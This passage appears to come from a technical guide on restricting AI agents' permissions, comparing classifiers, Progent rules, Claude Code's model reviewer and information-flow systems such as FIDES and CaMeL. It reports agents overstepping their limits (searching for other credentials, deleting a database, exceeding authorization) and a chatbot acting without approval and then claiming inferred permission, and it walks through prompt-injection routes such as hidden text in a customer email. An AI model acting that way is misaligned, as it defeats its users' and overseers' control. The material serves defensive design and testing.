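Noyan argues that a better classifier would add little benefit because the permission labels are too broad. The label `database_read` alone accounts for 34% of the excess risk at the recommended setting. It covers both a harmless product table and a table of salaries, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. Noyan proposes splitting the label by the sensitivity of the data.

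Splitting the label would reduce the harm from a wrong grant, as it would for any permission that covers two actions with different risks. Whether it would reduce the number of wrong grants is less clear. The tasks' correct answers use the same coarse labels, so a perfect classifier could reproduce every one of them. People can apply the labels consistently too. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan), the earlier paper that introduced the tasks, reports almost perfect agreement (0.967, where 1 is perfect) with a human review of 60 tasks, although this was after the reviewers had settled disagreements. If a careful reader can tell that a task doesn't need the database, a classifier that grants it anyway has misjudged the task, which could happen with finer labels too.

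Coarse labels also don't explain the under-grants, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Finer labels could make under-granting worse. Noyan found that the classifier did worst on permissions that were rare in the data, and splitting a label leaves fewer examples of each part.

A more promising approach is to write rules for some permissions and have a model predict the others. Noyan simulated this by using a fixed list of rules to decide whether to grant `email_send_external` and leaving the other permissions to the classifier. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and under-grants fell from 21% to 18%. A company could likewise write rules for the few permissions that cause most of its excess risk.

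### One invented company

All of Noyan's figures come from one synthetic company. A language model wrote the tasks and labelled them in a separate pass. Noyan then revised the company's policy and the tasks together, which cut the number of tasks exceeding their department's ceiling from 46 to 3. This was useful for finding errors in the policy, but it also made the ceilings fit the work better than they would in a company whose rules and habits had diverged over years.

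The same six departments appear in training and testing, so the classifier may have learned what a department such as Finance usually needs without learning to work out what a task needs. Noyan suggests training on five departments and testing on the sixth, which would show how the classifier performs when a company reorganises or starts a new team.

Real requests are also vaguer than written test cases. The account manager may say only "Can you deal with this?", with all the details in the email she is looking at. A system that predicts permissions from her words alone would have almost no information about the task.

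### When an outsider writes part of the task

Giving the classifier the email would solve that problem but create a worse one, because the customer's text could then influence which permissions are granted. Noyan warns that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". If the email asks for the three latest contracts, for example, permission to read contracts would appear necessary for the task. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

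An outsider's text can get into the task description if the account manager pastes the enquiry into her request, or if her company automatically starts a task for each incoming email. GitHub's workflow similarly acted on an issue that anyone could post. If the classifier fails completely, the role ceiling still applies, but in Noyan's company that leaves an average of 22.35 of the 31 points. Noyan's third layer, a set of rules against certain pairs of permissions, would remove a little more in some departments.

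Conseca's separation is the better approach here. The software that sets the grant should receive the account manager's own words, plus facts from records that outsiders can't edit. The agent reads the email later, within limits it can't change. When a task starts automatically, there is no request from the account manager, so the company should use a grant that a person has written for that type of task. Both choices will leave the agent without permissions it needs more often, because the grant is set without knowing what the email says.

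### When a grant proves too small

Every method will sometimes leave the agent without a permission it needs, so the company has to plan for refusals. The service or gateway should refuse the call, and the program around the model should not widen the grant just because the agent asks. Conseca sends the refusal back to the agent with the reason for the rule, so the agent can try another way. Its prototype gives up if commands keep failing, after at most ten. Another attempt is harmless if it stays within the grant, unlike the PocketOS agent's search for a token.

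*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that four models, tested on 286 tasks in several configurations, exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of attempts. Ordinary pressures in the task caused more of these violations than planted instructions did. Agents that asked the person before finishing were more likely to stay within their limits, so an agent needs an easy way to ask when it is refused permission.

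A request for more access should identify the one missing permission, the resource and the step that needs it, and should appear next to the user's original task. For the account manager, a reasonable request would be "read the technical data sheet for this product, to answer the customer's second question". She is more likely to notice that "read the contracts folder" is unreasonable if she sees it beside her instruction to send a brochure. The added permission should expire when the task ends. If it would exceed the role ceiling, she shouldn't be able to approve it, and the request should go to whoever maintains the ceiling.

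The program can also check the planned steps before the agent does anything that is hard to reverse. If the agent lacks permission to add a note to the customer's record, the account manager should find out before the reply goes out. A company can find such gaps even earlier by running a classifier in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, where it records the tasks it would have stopped but lets them continue.

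Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning implies that refusals will draw complaints but excess access won't. After a few dozen enquiries, someone should therefore also look for permissions the agent hasn't used in any reply. Removing one might stop the agent from answering an unusual enquiry next month, but it could then ask for the permission back.

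## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The account manager can write "attach only the brochure" at the top of her request, but that doesn't restrict what the agent can attach. The model receives the instruction as text, just as it receives the customer's email. If the agent attaches a contract instead, the mail service will send it. Li and colleagues count the PocketOS and OpenClaw deletions among several cases in which agents acted against written instructions. They argue that agents can ignore or misread such instructions, and that the instructions can become less effective over a long session.

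Instructions are still worth writing because they make unwanted calls less likely. But a limit has to hold even when the model makes an unwanted call, so something outside the model must block the call or make it impossible.

### Where to put a limit

| Place | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A credential that nobody issues | Every use of the missing access, by any route | Whatever the agent's other credentials allow, including ones it finds |
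| A check in the receiving service | Forbidden requests by any route, even with a stolen token | Harmful requests that the service can't distinguish from permitted ones |
| A proxy between the agent and its tools | Calls with forbidden arguments, even if the service offers only broad scopes | Calls that don't go through the proxy |
| An operating-system sandbox | Access to files, programs and network addresses outside a fixed set | Misuse of a permitted connection |

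Withholding a credential is the simplest of these measures, since no email can make the agent use access it doesn't have. If a task needs the credential, the company can have a separate program hold it instead of the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe one such design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation and the program carries out only an operation that matches it.

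A service that checks each request covers every route to its data, but it can approve the wrong file if it checks only the name. If someone replaces `brochure.pdf` between the check and the download, the agent gets a file that nobody approved. ZTAC, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the actual file before deciding whether to allow the request and checks again when the operation reaches the file.

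A proxy, such as a gateway in front of an old database, is useful where a service's own permissions are too coarse. Gmail's permissions, for example, don't let an agent draft emails without also letting it send them. Agents that work through a browser act through clicks rather than well-defined tool calls, so a system called ceLLMate intercepts the web requests that those clicks produce.

A sandbox also limits the tools themselves. For example, a sandbox around a file-conversion tool's process can stop it from opening other folders, while a proxy that approves the call can't monitor what the tool does afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

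The account manager's company will probably need several of these. It can withhold from the agent any credential for deleting mail, set the drive to block requests outside the brochure folder, and put a proxy in front of the mail service to check recipients and attachments. A sandbox would add protection only for the other files on her laptop.

### A Progent rule for the account manager's agent

*Progent* (2025) describes software that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. This is deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code makes each decision and gives the same answer every time without consulting a language model. In Progent's notation, a rule for the reply to the customer could look like this:

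```
allow send_email when {
    to == ["buyer@customer.example"],
    cc == [],
    bcc == [],
    attachments == ["brochure.pdf"]
}
```

All four conditions must hold. When the agent calls `send_email`, Progent does the following:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts any that forbid calls ahead of those that allow them.
2. It fills in the actual recipient, attachments and other arguments.
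3. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the result.
4. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call.

If hidden text in the enquiry leads the agent to attach a contract, the last condition fails and Progent blocks the message. Progent can then end the run, ask the user, or return an explanation to the agent. In their tests, the developers had it return an explanation so that a hijacked agent could still finish the original task.

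How well the rule works depends on how well its author knows the tool. If she forgot the `bcc` line, the agent could copy the reply to anyone. The rule also doesn't check the body of the message. Progent excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the access a task needs and those that affect only what the agent writes to its user.

Few people would write such rules for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools, much as in Conseca. Neither includes the customer's address, so the first draft might let the agent send the brochure to anyone. After the agent opens the enquiry, the model can propose an update that adds the address.

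An attacker could influence this update, because the model now reads the customer's text. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Limiting the recipient to the customer would go through automatically, while adding the contracts folder would need approval. In the developers' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

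The solver establishes that the new policy allows nothing the first one didn't, but not that it is right for the task. If the first policy allowed any recipient, text planted by an attacker could lead the model to narrow it to the attacker's address, and Progent would accept the change. It would also accept a policy that allowed nothing, which would stop the work.

A company can add fixed rules that Progent applies before the task's own rules. A fixed prohibition works like part of a role ceiling, because the task's policy can't override it. But a fixed permission also takes precedence. If the company's rules allow all reading, a narrower policy for the account manager's task can't stop the agent from reading the contracts.

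### How well Progent worked

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. Their paper first appeared in April 2025. In its current version, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies in both tests.

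The paper is less precise about how much legitimate work Progent blocks. It shows task-completion rates in charts and describes them in the text only as maintained on AgentDojo and comparable to the undefended agent's on ASB. When other models ran the agent, task completion without an attack stayed level or fell slightly. A company considering Progent would need to measure the effect on its own tasks.

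The attack figures come from a strict test in which Progent accepted every proposed expansion, to imitate a user who approves everything. But on AgentDojo the developers made the test more lenient by allowing non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so the 1.0% is better evidence that Progent stops harmful actions than that it limits what a hijacked agent can read.

Progent prevents fewer attacks on newer models because fewer succeed without it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is similar, but Progent stops about 6 attacks in 100 instead of 39.

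Most of the reduction in successful attacks comes from the first draft of the policy. With updates turned off, attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Most of the remaining failures on ASB came from attack tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. The developers doubt that a person could have identified these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust. No attack succeeded when people used that knowledge to write the rules.

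*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that planted text might cause an update to relax them. The solver deals with the second problem as long as whoever approves expansions reads them. Progent cannot check whether the original rules were correct and complete.

### Code, a model or a person

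The company can have fixed code, a person, or a model reviewer decide whether the agent's calls may go ahead. A model reviewer is a language model that makes this decision about another agent's actions.

| Decider | Predictability | Flexibility | Effort | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Same answer for the same call | Only the distinctions someone wrote down | Writing and updating rules | Limits visible in a call's arguments, such as the recipient |
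| Model reviewer | Answers can vary, and errors are hard to foresee | Can judge unfamiliar actions against the user's request | Little for the user, some computing for each call | Varied work for which nobody can list the safe actions |
| Person | Depends on attention and knowledge | Knows what she wanted and can change her mind | An interruption for each decision | A rare, important action that she understands |

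Code is the best way to check the recipient and attachment in the account manager's reply. It can check thousands of messages the same way, and an administrator can test the rule before anyone relies on it. But code can't judge whether a paragraph in the body gives away too much. A model reviewer might notice a paragraph copied from a contract, and the account manager certainly could if she read the draft.

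Human review of an agent's permissions works best when the reviewer understands both the task and the security risks. In one Progent configuration, a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it, and no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The developers assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would refuse to let the agent send money to arbitrary recipients. Many users won't be that careful, particularly after dozens of similar approval requests.

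### The model reviewer in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a detailed account of a model reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewer is part of auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 as an alternative to turning off all permission prompts (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

Many calls never reach the reviewer, because Anthropic lets the agent read and search files, and edit files within the current project, without review. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote its account. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the call, it checks the same material again, reasoning step by step.

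The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Leaving out tool results keeps planted text away from the reviewer, but it also removes useful evidence. If the account manager wrote only "reply to this customer", the reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent took the address from the customer's record or from a hidden instruction.

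The reviewer looks for evidence that the user authorised the action itself. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user hadn't named that job. It also blocks the agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, which is how the PocketOS agent found its token.

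Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary calls by its employees, real cases where the agent overstepped, and invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Invented leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it more than doubles the number of dangerous calls let through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

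At a 0.4% error rate, a task with 100 harmless calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent. Auto mode therefore returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it involves the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode's reviewer with people. A research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have caught only six more than auto mode alone, and 110 would have got past both. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Still, the gap is too large to assume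 that asking a person is always safer.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt-injection attacks on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when those models had no permission checks, so this result is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness. The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more informative. Its model reviewer, Auto-review, reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the second figure may be out of date.

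Attackers can do better against a reviewer when they look for its weaknesses. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and the reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7%. Independent testers have also found that auto mode lets through many actions that exceed what the user authorised, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

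Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company can also supplement the reviewer with fixed rules. Prohibitions in Claude Code's settings apply in every mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off in settings that employees can't override. A project's files, which an outsider may have written, can't switch auto mode on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

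### Twenty-one proposals and five products

None of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed combines low effort for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Eleven have formally defined rules, and twelve use deterministic enforcement. Because some systems already combine two of the three, Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is achievable.

Progent may now come close to this. Michael and Roesner classify its rules as ones that users specify exactly, but they cite the August 2025 version. In the current version, a model drafts the rules, a solver compares them and ordinary code enforces them. Having a model draft the rules saves the user effort, but she depends on the model's guess about what the task needs, and she may not understand the rules well enough to correct a wrong guess.

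The survey also found that only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. No team had formally verified (mathematically proved) that its enforcement code does what the rules require.

Michael and Roesner then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Most relied on frequent prompts, and the usual alternative was a model reviewer that users could barely control.

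| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Users couldn't withdraw access to a folder within the app |
| Codex | Users could turn its model reviewer on or off, but only for all tools in a session |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | It asked about every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
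| ChatGPT in agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser, which could open Gmail |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling of these because the setting misled users. Claude's log marked the call that created the draft as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool entirely.

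Cowork's folder access could also last longer than its users would expect. A new session started without the old permission, but the earlier session stayed in the app's history and regained its access when someone reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to end that access permanently were to revoke it through the computer's operating system or to uninstall the app.

Anthropic has since made the choice of who reviews Claude's actions more explicit. Its guide to Claude's browser extension lists three modes: asking before each action, having an automatic check review each action, and skipping approvals. The automatic check is the default in the Cowork side panel. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It did not say there whether it had changed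 the "Needs approval" setting or Cowork's folder access.

Clearer names address part of Michael and Roesner's complaint, but a user who doesn't want frequent prompts still has to rely on a model reviewer. In Claude Code, an organisation can also set a connected tool to "ask". Claude Code then won't approve that tool's calls automatically, even in the mode that skips other prompts. The account manager's employer could use this setting for sending mail and leave searches to the reviewer.

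### Testing the limits

Zhou and Zhang recommend examining both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible. An agent may complete a hundred enquiries without touching the contracts, even though it could have opened them at any time. A tester should therefore make the forbidden calls directly, using the agent's credential but no model. For the account manager's agent, she could try to:

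- send the customer a contract instead of the brochure
- send the brochure with a stranger in blind copy
- open a contract through the search tool's preview
- delete the customer's message
- send mail from the agent's computer without going through the proxy

Anyone testing the limits should use test accounts and harmless files, and look in the recipient's mailbox to see what arrived, because logs of attempted calls can be misleading. For one attack, the AgentDojo benchmark counted any attempted call as a success, even if Progent had blocked it, so Progent's developers had to correct those results by hand.

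One attempt may be enough to test a fixed rule on a particular call, provided the tester repeats the test whenever the rule or tool changes. Testing a model reviewer takes many more attempts, with different wording. Even if the reviewer stops all 100 forbidden calls in a test, its true miss rate on calls of that kind could be as high as 3%.

The tester should also run a set of ordinary tasks with the limits on and off. Agents fail some tasks even without limits, so only the difference between the two runs shows how much the limits hinder them. For each blocked task, she should record whether the agent found another permitted way, asked for help or gave up. If the agent sends the reply but leaves no note in the database, the task should count as a failure, even if the agent reports success.

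To test withdrawal of access, Michael and Roesner disconnected a service, repeated a request, and checked whether the agent failed and whether the app's menus showed the change. The Cowork result suggests testing old sessions too, because they may still have access even when a new session correctly has none.

The tester should also withdraw access mid-task, for example after the agent has opened the brochure but before it sends the reply. The next request to the drive should fail, but other work may continue. Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent can keep going after the first changes its plan, that a saved copy can outlast access to the original, and that a retry can repeat an action whose outcome was unclear. The tester should check for each of these, and for messages still waiting to be sent. She should record the time between the withdrawal and the first refused request, and what the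 agent sent in that time.

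## Permitted actions that do harm in combination

An agent can pass all of these tests and still leak data through calls that its grant allows. The account manager's agent may read the customer's record and send mail to the customer. Suppose the record includes an internal note of the lowest price she will accept, and the enquiry contains a hidden instruction to reveal that price. The agent can read the record and send a reply with the price in the body. Both calls match the grant, and the Progent rule allows the email because the recipient and attachment are correct.

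With a broader grant, the same two steps could leak the whole customer database. Li and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which an agent searches a disk, compresses the files it finds and emails the archive. A user might have good reasons to allow each of those tools. A check can catch the leak only if it takes into account the agent's earlier actions or the source of the data in the call.

### The lethal trifecta

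An attacker can use an agent to steal private data if the agent has access to the data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The attacker plants an instruction in the content, and the agent can follow it by fetching the data and sending it out.

External communication includes more than email. Any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, can send out stolen data in the address it requests. A link can also leak data this way when the user clicks it. Removing the agent's email tool therefore doesn't stop it from sending data out if it can still open web pages.

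Sometimes one tool meets all three conditions. Anyone can send email to a mailbox, which also holds private messages and can be used to send new ones. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues and private repositories, and publish proposed code changes. Noma's GitLost attack used the same combination a year later.

Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. An agent that analyses customer records but has no access to mail or the web avoids the combination. The account manager's agent can't, because its job is to answer an outsider's email using company data.

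The test also covers only theft. The PocketOS agent destroyed a database without an attacker's text or any need to send data out.

### Forbidding pairs of permissions

One remedy is a rule that stops an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together. Noyan wrote three such rules for the invented company in his experiments. When a grant contains both permissions in a pair, the software removes one, unless the company's written policy authorises the department to combine them.

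| Forbidden pair | Permission removed | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Read the database and make web requests | Web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Read the database and send external email | External email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
| Read uploaded files and make web requests | Web requests | None |

The rules don't depend on the wording of the task, so planted text can't change them. But they exempt departments whose work needs the combination, and those departments remain exposed. Customer Success, the department closest to the account manager's, may both read the database and email outsiders because it sends renewal proposals to customers. The rule would therefore not stop the account manager's agent from leaking the lowest price.

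Noyan first applied the rules after the role ceiling and the classifier that predicts which permissions a task needs. The rules changed nothing on the 100 test tasks, because no forbidden pair got past the classifier. When he then removed the exemptions, the rules took away a permission in seven tasks, correctly in only one. The share of tasks that lacked a needed permission rose from 23% to 28%.

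The rules may still be useful as a backup when the classifier fails, so Noyan also tested them without it. Each agent then had every permission in its department's role ceiling. The rules reduced three of the six ceilings, measured in his risk points, but also blocked legitimate work in all three departments.

| Department | Ceiling before | Ceiling after | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
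| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |

In each case the agent lost permission to make web requests, which is worth three points. Of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair that blocked them. Most needed the web but not the other permission in the pair. For example, every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so the third rule removed web access from every Data and Analytics task. None of the 28 tasks it blocked there involved an uploaded file.

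A check during execution should spare those 56 tasks. The agent would keep both permissions, and the software would step in only when the agent had used one and tried to use the other. Noyan proposes this but did not test it, since a test requires a working agent rather than a list of task descriptions. Sparing all 56 is the best case, because his labels list only the permissions a task needs. A real agent might look something up in the database unnecessarily and then lose access to the web.

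Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Even with this history, a rule that forbids a pair of actions can't detect whether any data passed from one to the other. For example, an analyst's agent might read a table of product codes and then look up an exchange rate. A rule against that pair would block the lookup, even though nothing from the table would leave the company.

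### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, tracks the data itself. Each piece of data has a label, and anything the agent makes from that data inherits the label. Ordinary code checks the labels before a sensitive action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this method to agents.

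In FIDES a label can have two parts. One gives the data's origin, which is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written or altered it. The other gives its sensitivity, as the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, the result is untrusted if either input was, and only people who could read both inputs may read it:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a summary of both.

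Before the agent sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R*, the code can test two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** untrusted text did not influence the decision to send or the choice of recipient.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient may read the data, so *R* ⊆ readers(*d*).

The second condition alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, as Costa and colleagues point out, but it limits what an attacker can obtain. A company that tests only the first condition assumes that the user meant to share whatever she asked the agent to send. The example below requires both conditions.

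Because a language model doesn't keep its inputs apart, the simplest tracker has one label for the model's whole context (all the text it has received so far) and applies it to everything the model produces. For the account manager's task, the labels would change as follows:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the account manager's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
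| Open the enquiry | Untrusted; manager and customer | Untrusted; manager and customer |
| Open the brochure | Trusted; anyone | Untrusted; manager and customer |
| Look up the customer's record | Trusted; sales staff, including the manager | Untrusted; manager only |
| Send the reply to the customer | | Blocked |

The reply fails both conditions because the context contains the customer's text and the customer is no longer a permitted reader. Blocking it stops the agent from leaking the lowest price, but the same conditions would also block an honest reply that used nothing from the record, because the tracker can't detect which parts of the context the model used.

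### How FIDES and CaMeL keep the agent working

FIDES keeps restricted data away from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, the program around the model stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, can read the contents and answer a question about them. Its answer goes into another variable.

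In this version of the account manager's task, names beginning with # are variables. The last column shows what happens if hidden text contains a request for a contract that only sales staff may read.

| Call | Label for an ordinary enquiry | Label if hidden text asks for a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Open the enquiry as #email | Untrusted; manager and customer | Untrusted; manager and customer |
| Ask the quarantined model which document #email requests, as #request | Untrusted; manager and customer | Untrusted; manager and customer |
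| Search the drive for #request, as #file | Untrusted; manager and customer | **Untrusted; manager only** |
| Have the quarantined model draft a reply to #email, as #draft | Untrusted; manager and customer | Untrusted; manager and customer |
| Send #draft and #file to the customer | Sent | **Blocked** |

The planning model chose these calls from the account manager's request without reading the email, so the decision to send is trusted. The recipient is trusted too, provided the mail server has authenticated the sender's address. The draft and the file can be untrusted as long as the customer may read them. The hidden text can make the search return the contract instead, but the contract's label prevents the agent from sending it.

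Some tasks require the planning model to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the checks restrict its later calls. It can instead ask the quarantined model to answer yes or no or to choose from a short list, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang warn that a short answer can still have serious consequences. If the question is "is this draft approved for external release?", a "yes" could lead the agent to send out confidential data, so the company also has to decide whose "yes" to accept.

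CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it expresses the plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks how each value depends on others, and checks the company's policies at every tool call. For the account manager, the plan could contain the five calls in the table above.

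CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in how they handle unexpected content in the email. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on results that arrive while it runs, whereas a FIDES agent can open a variable and accept the restrictions that come with it. If the customer also asks for a meeting, CaMeL's plan has no step for booking one. FIDES can read the request but may then need a person's approval to book the meeting.

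### What the labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Without any defence, the agent carried out 152 of the planted attacks. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks turned off and to zero with them on. These counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

The zero depends on how the fields were labeled. A field counted as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will target, and the checks won't protect it from text in a field that it wrongly marked as trusted.

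The defence also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole context, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four areas was 84% without a defence, 50% with FIDES and 42% with the simple tracker. Some of the loss was intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. Other failures came from the model, which confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. With FIDES, OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, so current models would probably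 lose less. Kolluri and colleagues cite FIDES and CaMeL together for a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo, which doesn't show how the two compare.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison undervalues the labels. A company wouldn't let an undefended agent move money or send mail without asking someone, so the comparison should count those interruptions. With the o3-mini model, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without a person's help, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

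Their own system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and completed 59.1% of the tasks. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that would restrict it later. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it will make next. The model can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

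Endorsing an email like the one in the account manager's example is risky. If she endorses the enquiry without noticing the white text, the agent will trust the hidden instruction too. PRUDENTIA's results assume that people reject requests that come from an attack.

### Recovering after a block

As an agent combines more data, the set of permitted readers can only shrink, and one untrusted page makes the whole context untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

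*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent open a temporary branch to read such material. The branch starts with the main agent's label and returns only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level. If the company has decided to trust values of that form, the main agent can then continue without the stricter label. When APPA blocks a call, it lists the ways to make the call acceptable, such as getting approval for that one call.

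APPA also handles tools that read and send in a single call. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. APPA checks the label the agent would have after reading the ledger. If the software checked only the agent's label before the call, it would allow the email, because the agent would not yet have read the ledger.

On 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues designed, APPA completed 87–91% of tasks and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. The team also set up two versions of FIDES, which completed 36–46% of tasks. The policies for these versions left out several rules that the scenarios test, such as limits on exact recipients, so the results are weak evidence of how well FIDES could do. Removing the temporary branches gives a better measure of APPA's contribution, and it cut completion with one model from 88% to 56.5%. On a benchmark built by others,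 APPA again stopped every attack, but with the DeepSeek model it completed 64.2% of tasks under normal conditions, against 72.5% for one of the FIDES versions. The team did not use AgentDojo because its attacks no longer work on leading models, even undefended ones.

*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a result and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than seven alternatives, and no attack got through. But it also dropped the labels of a small fraction of attack inputs. A company that adopts such a method gets more work done but gives up some certainty.

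Someone still has to label the data and describe the tools. Michael and Roesner found that users of these systems often label their own request but not outside data or tools, so developers or the company have to do most of the work. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools and treats their results as "unknown", which causes no problems until the agent tries to use them in a sensitive action. The account manager's company could begin by labelling incoming mail and customer records, then label the rest when unknown data starts to block useful work.

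### What passes every check

Pair rules and labels are no better than single permissions at catching errors such as a wrong price sent to the right customer. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can't guard against a model making up information or misunderstanding its task.

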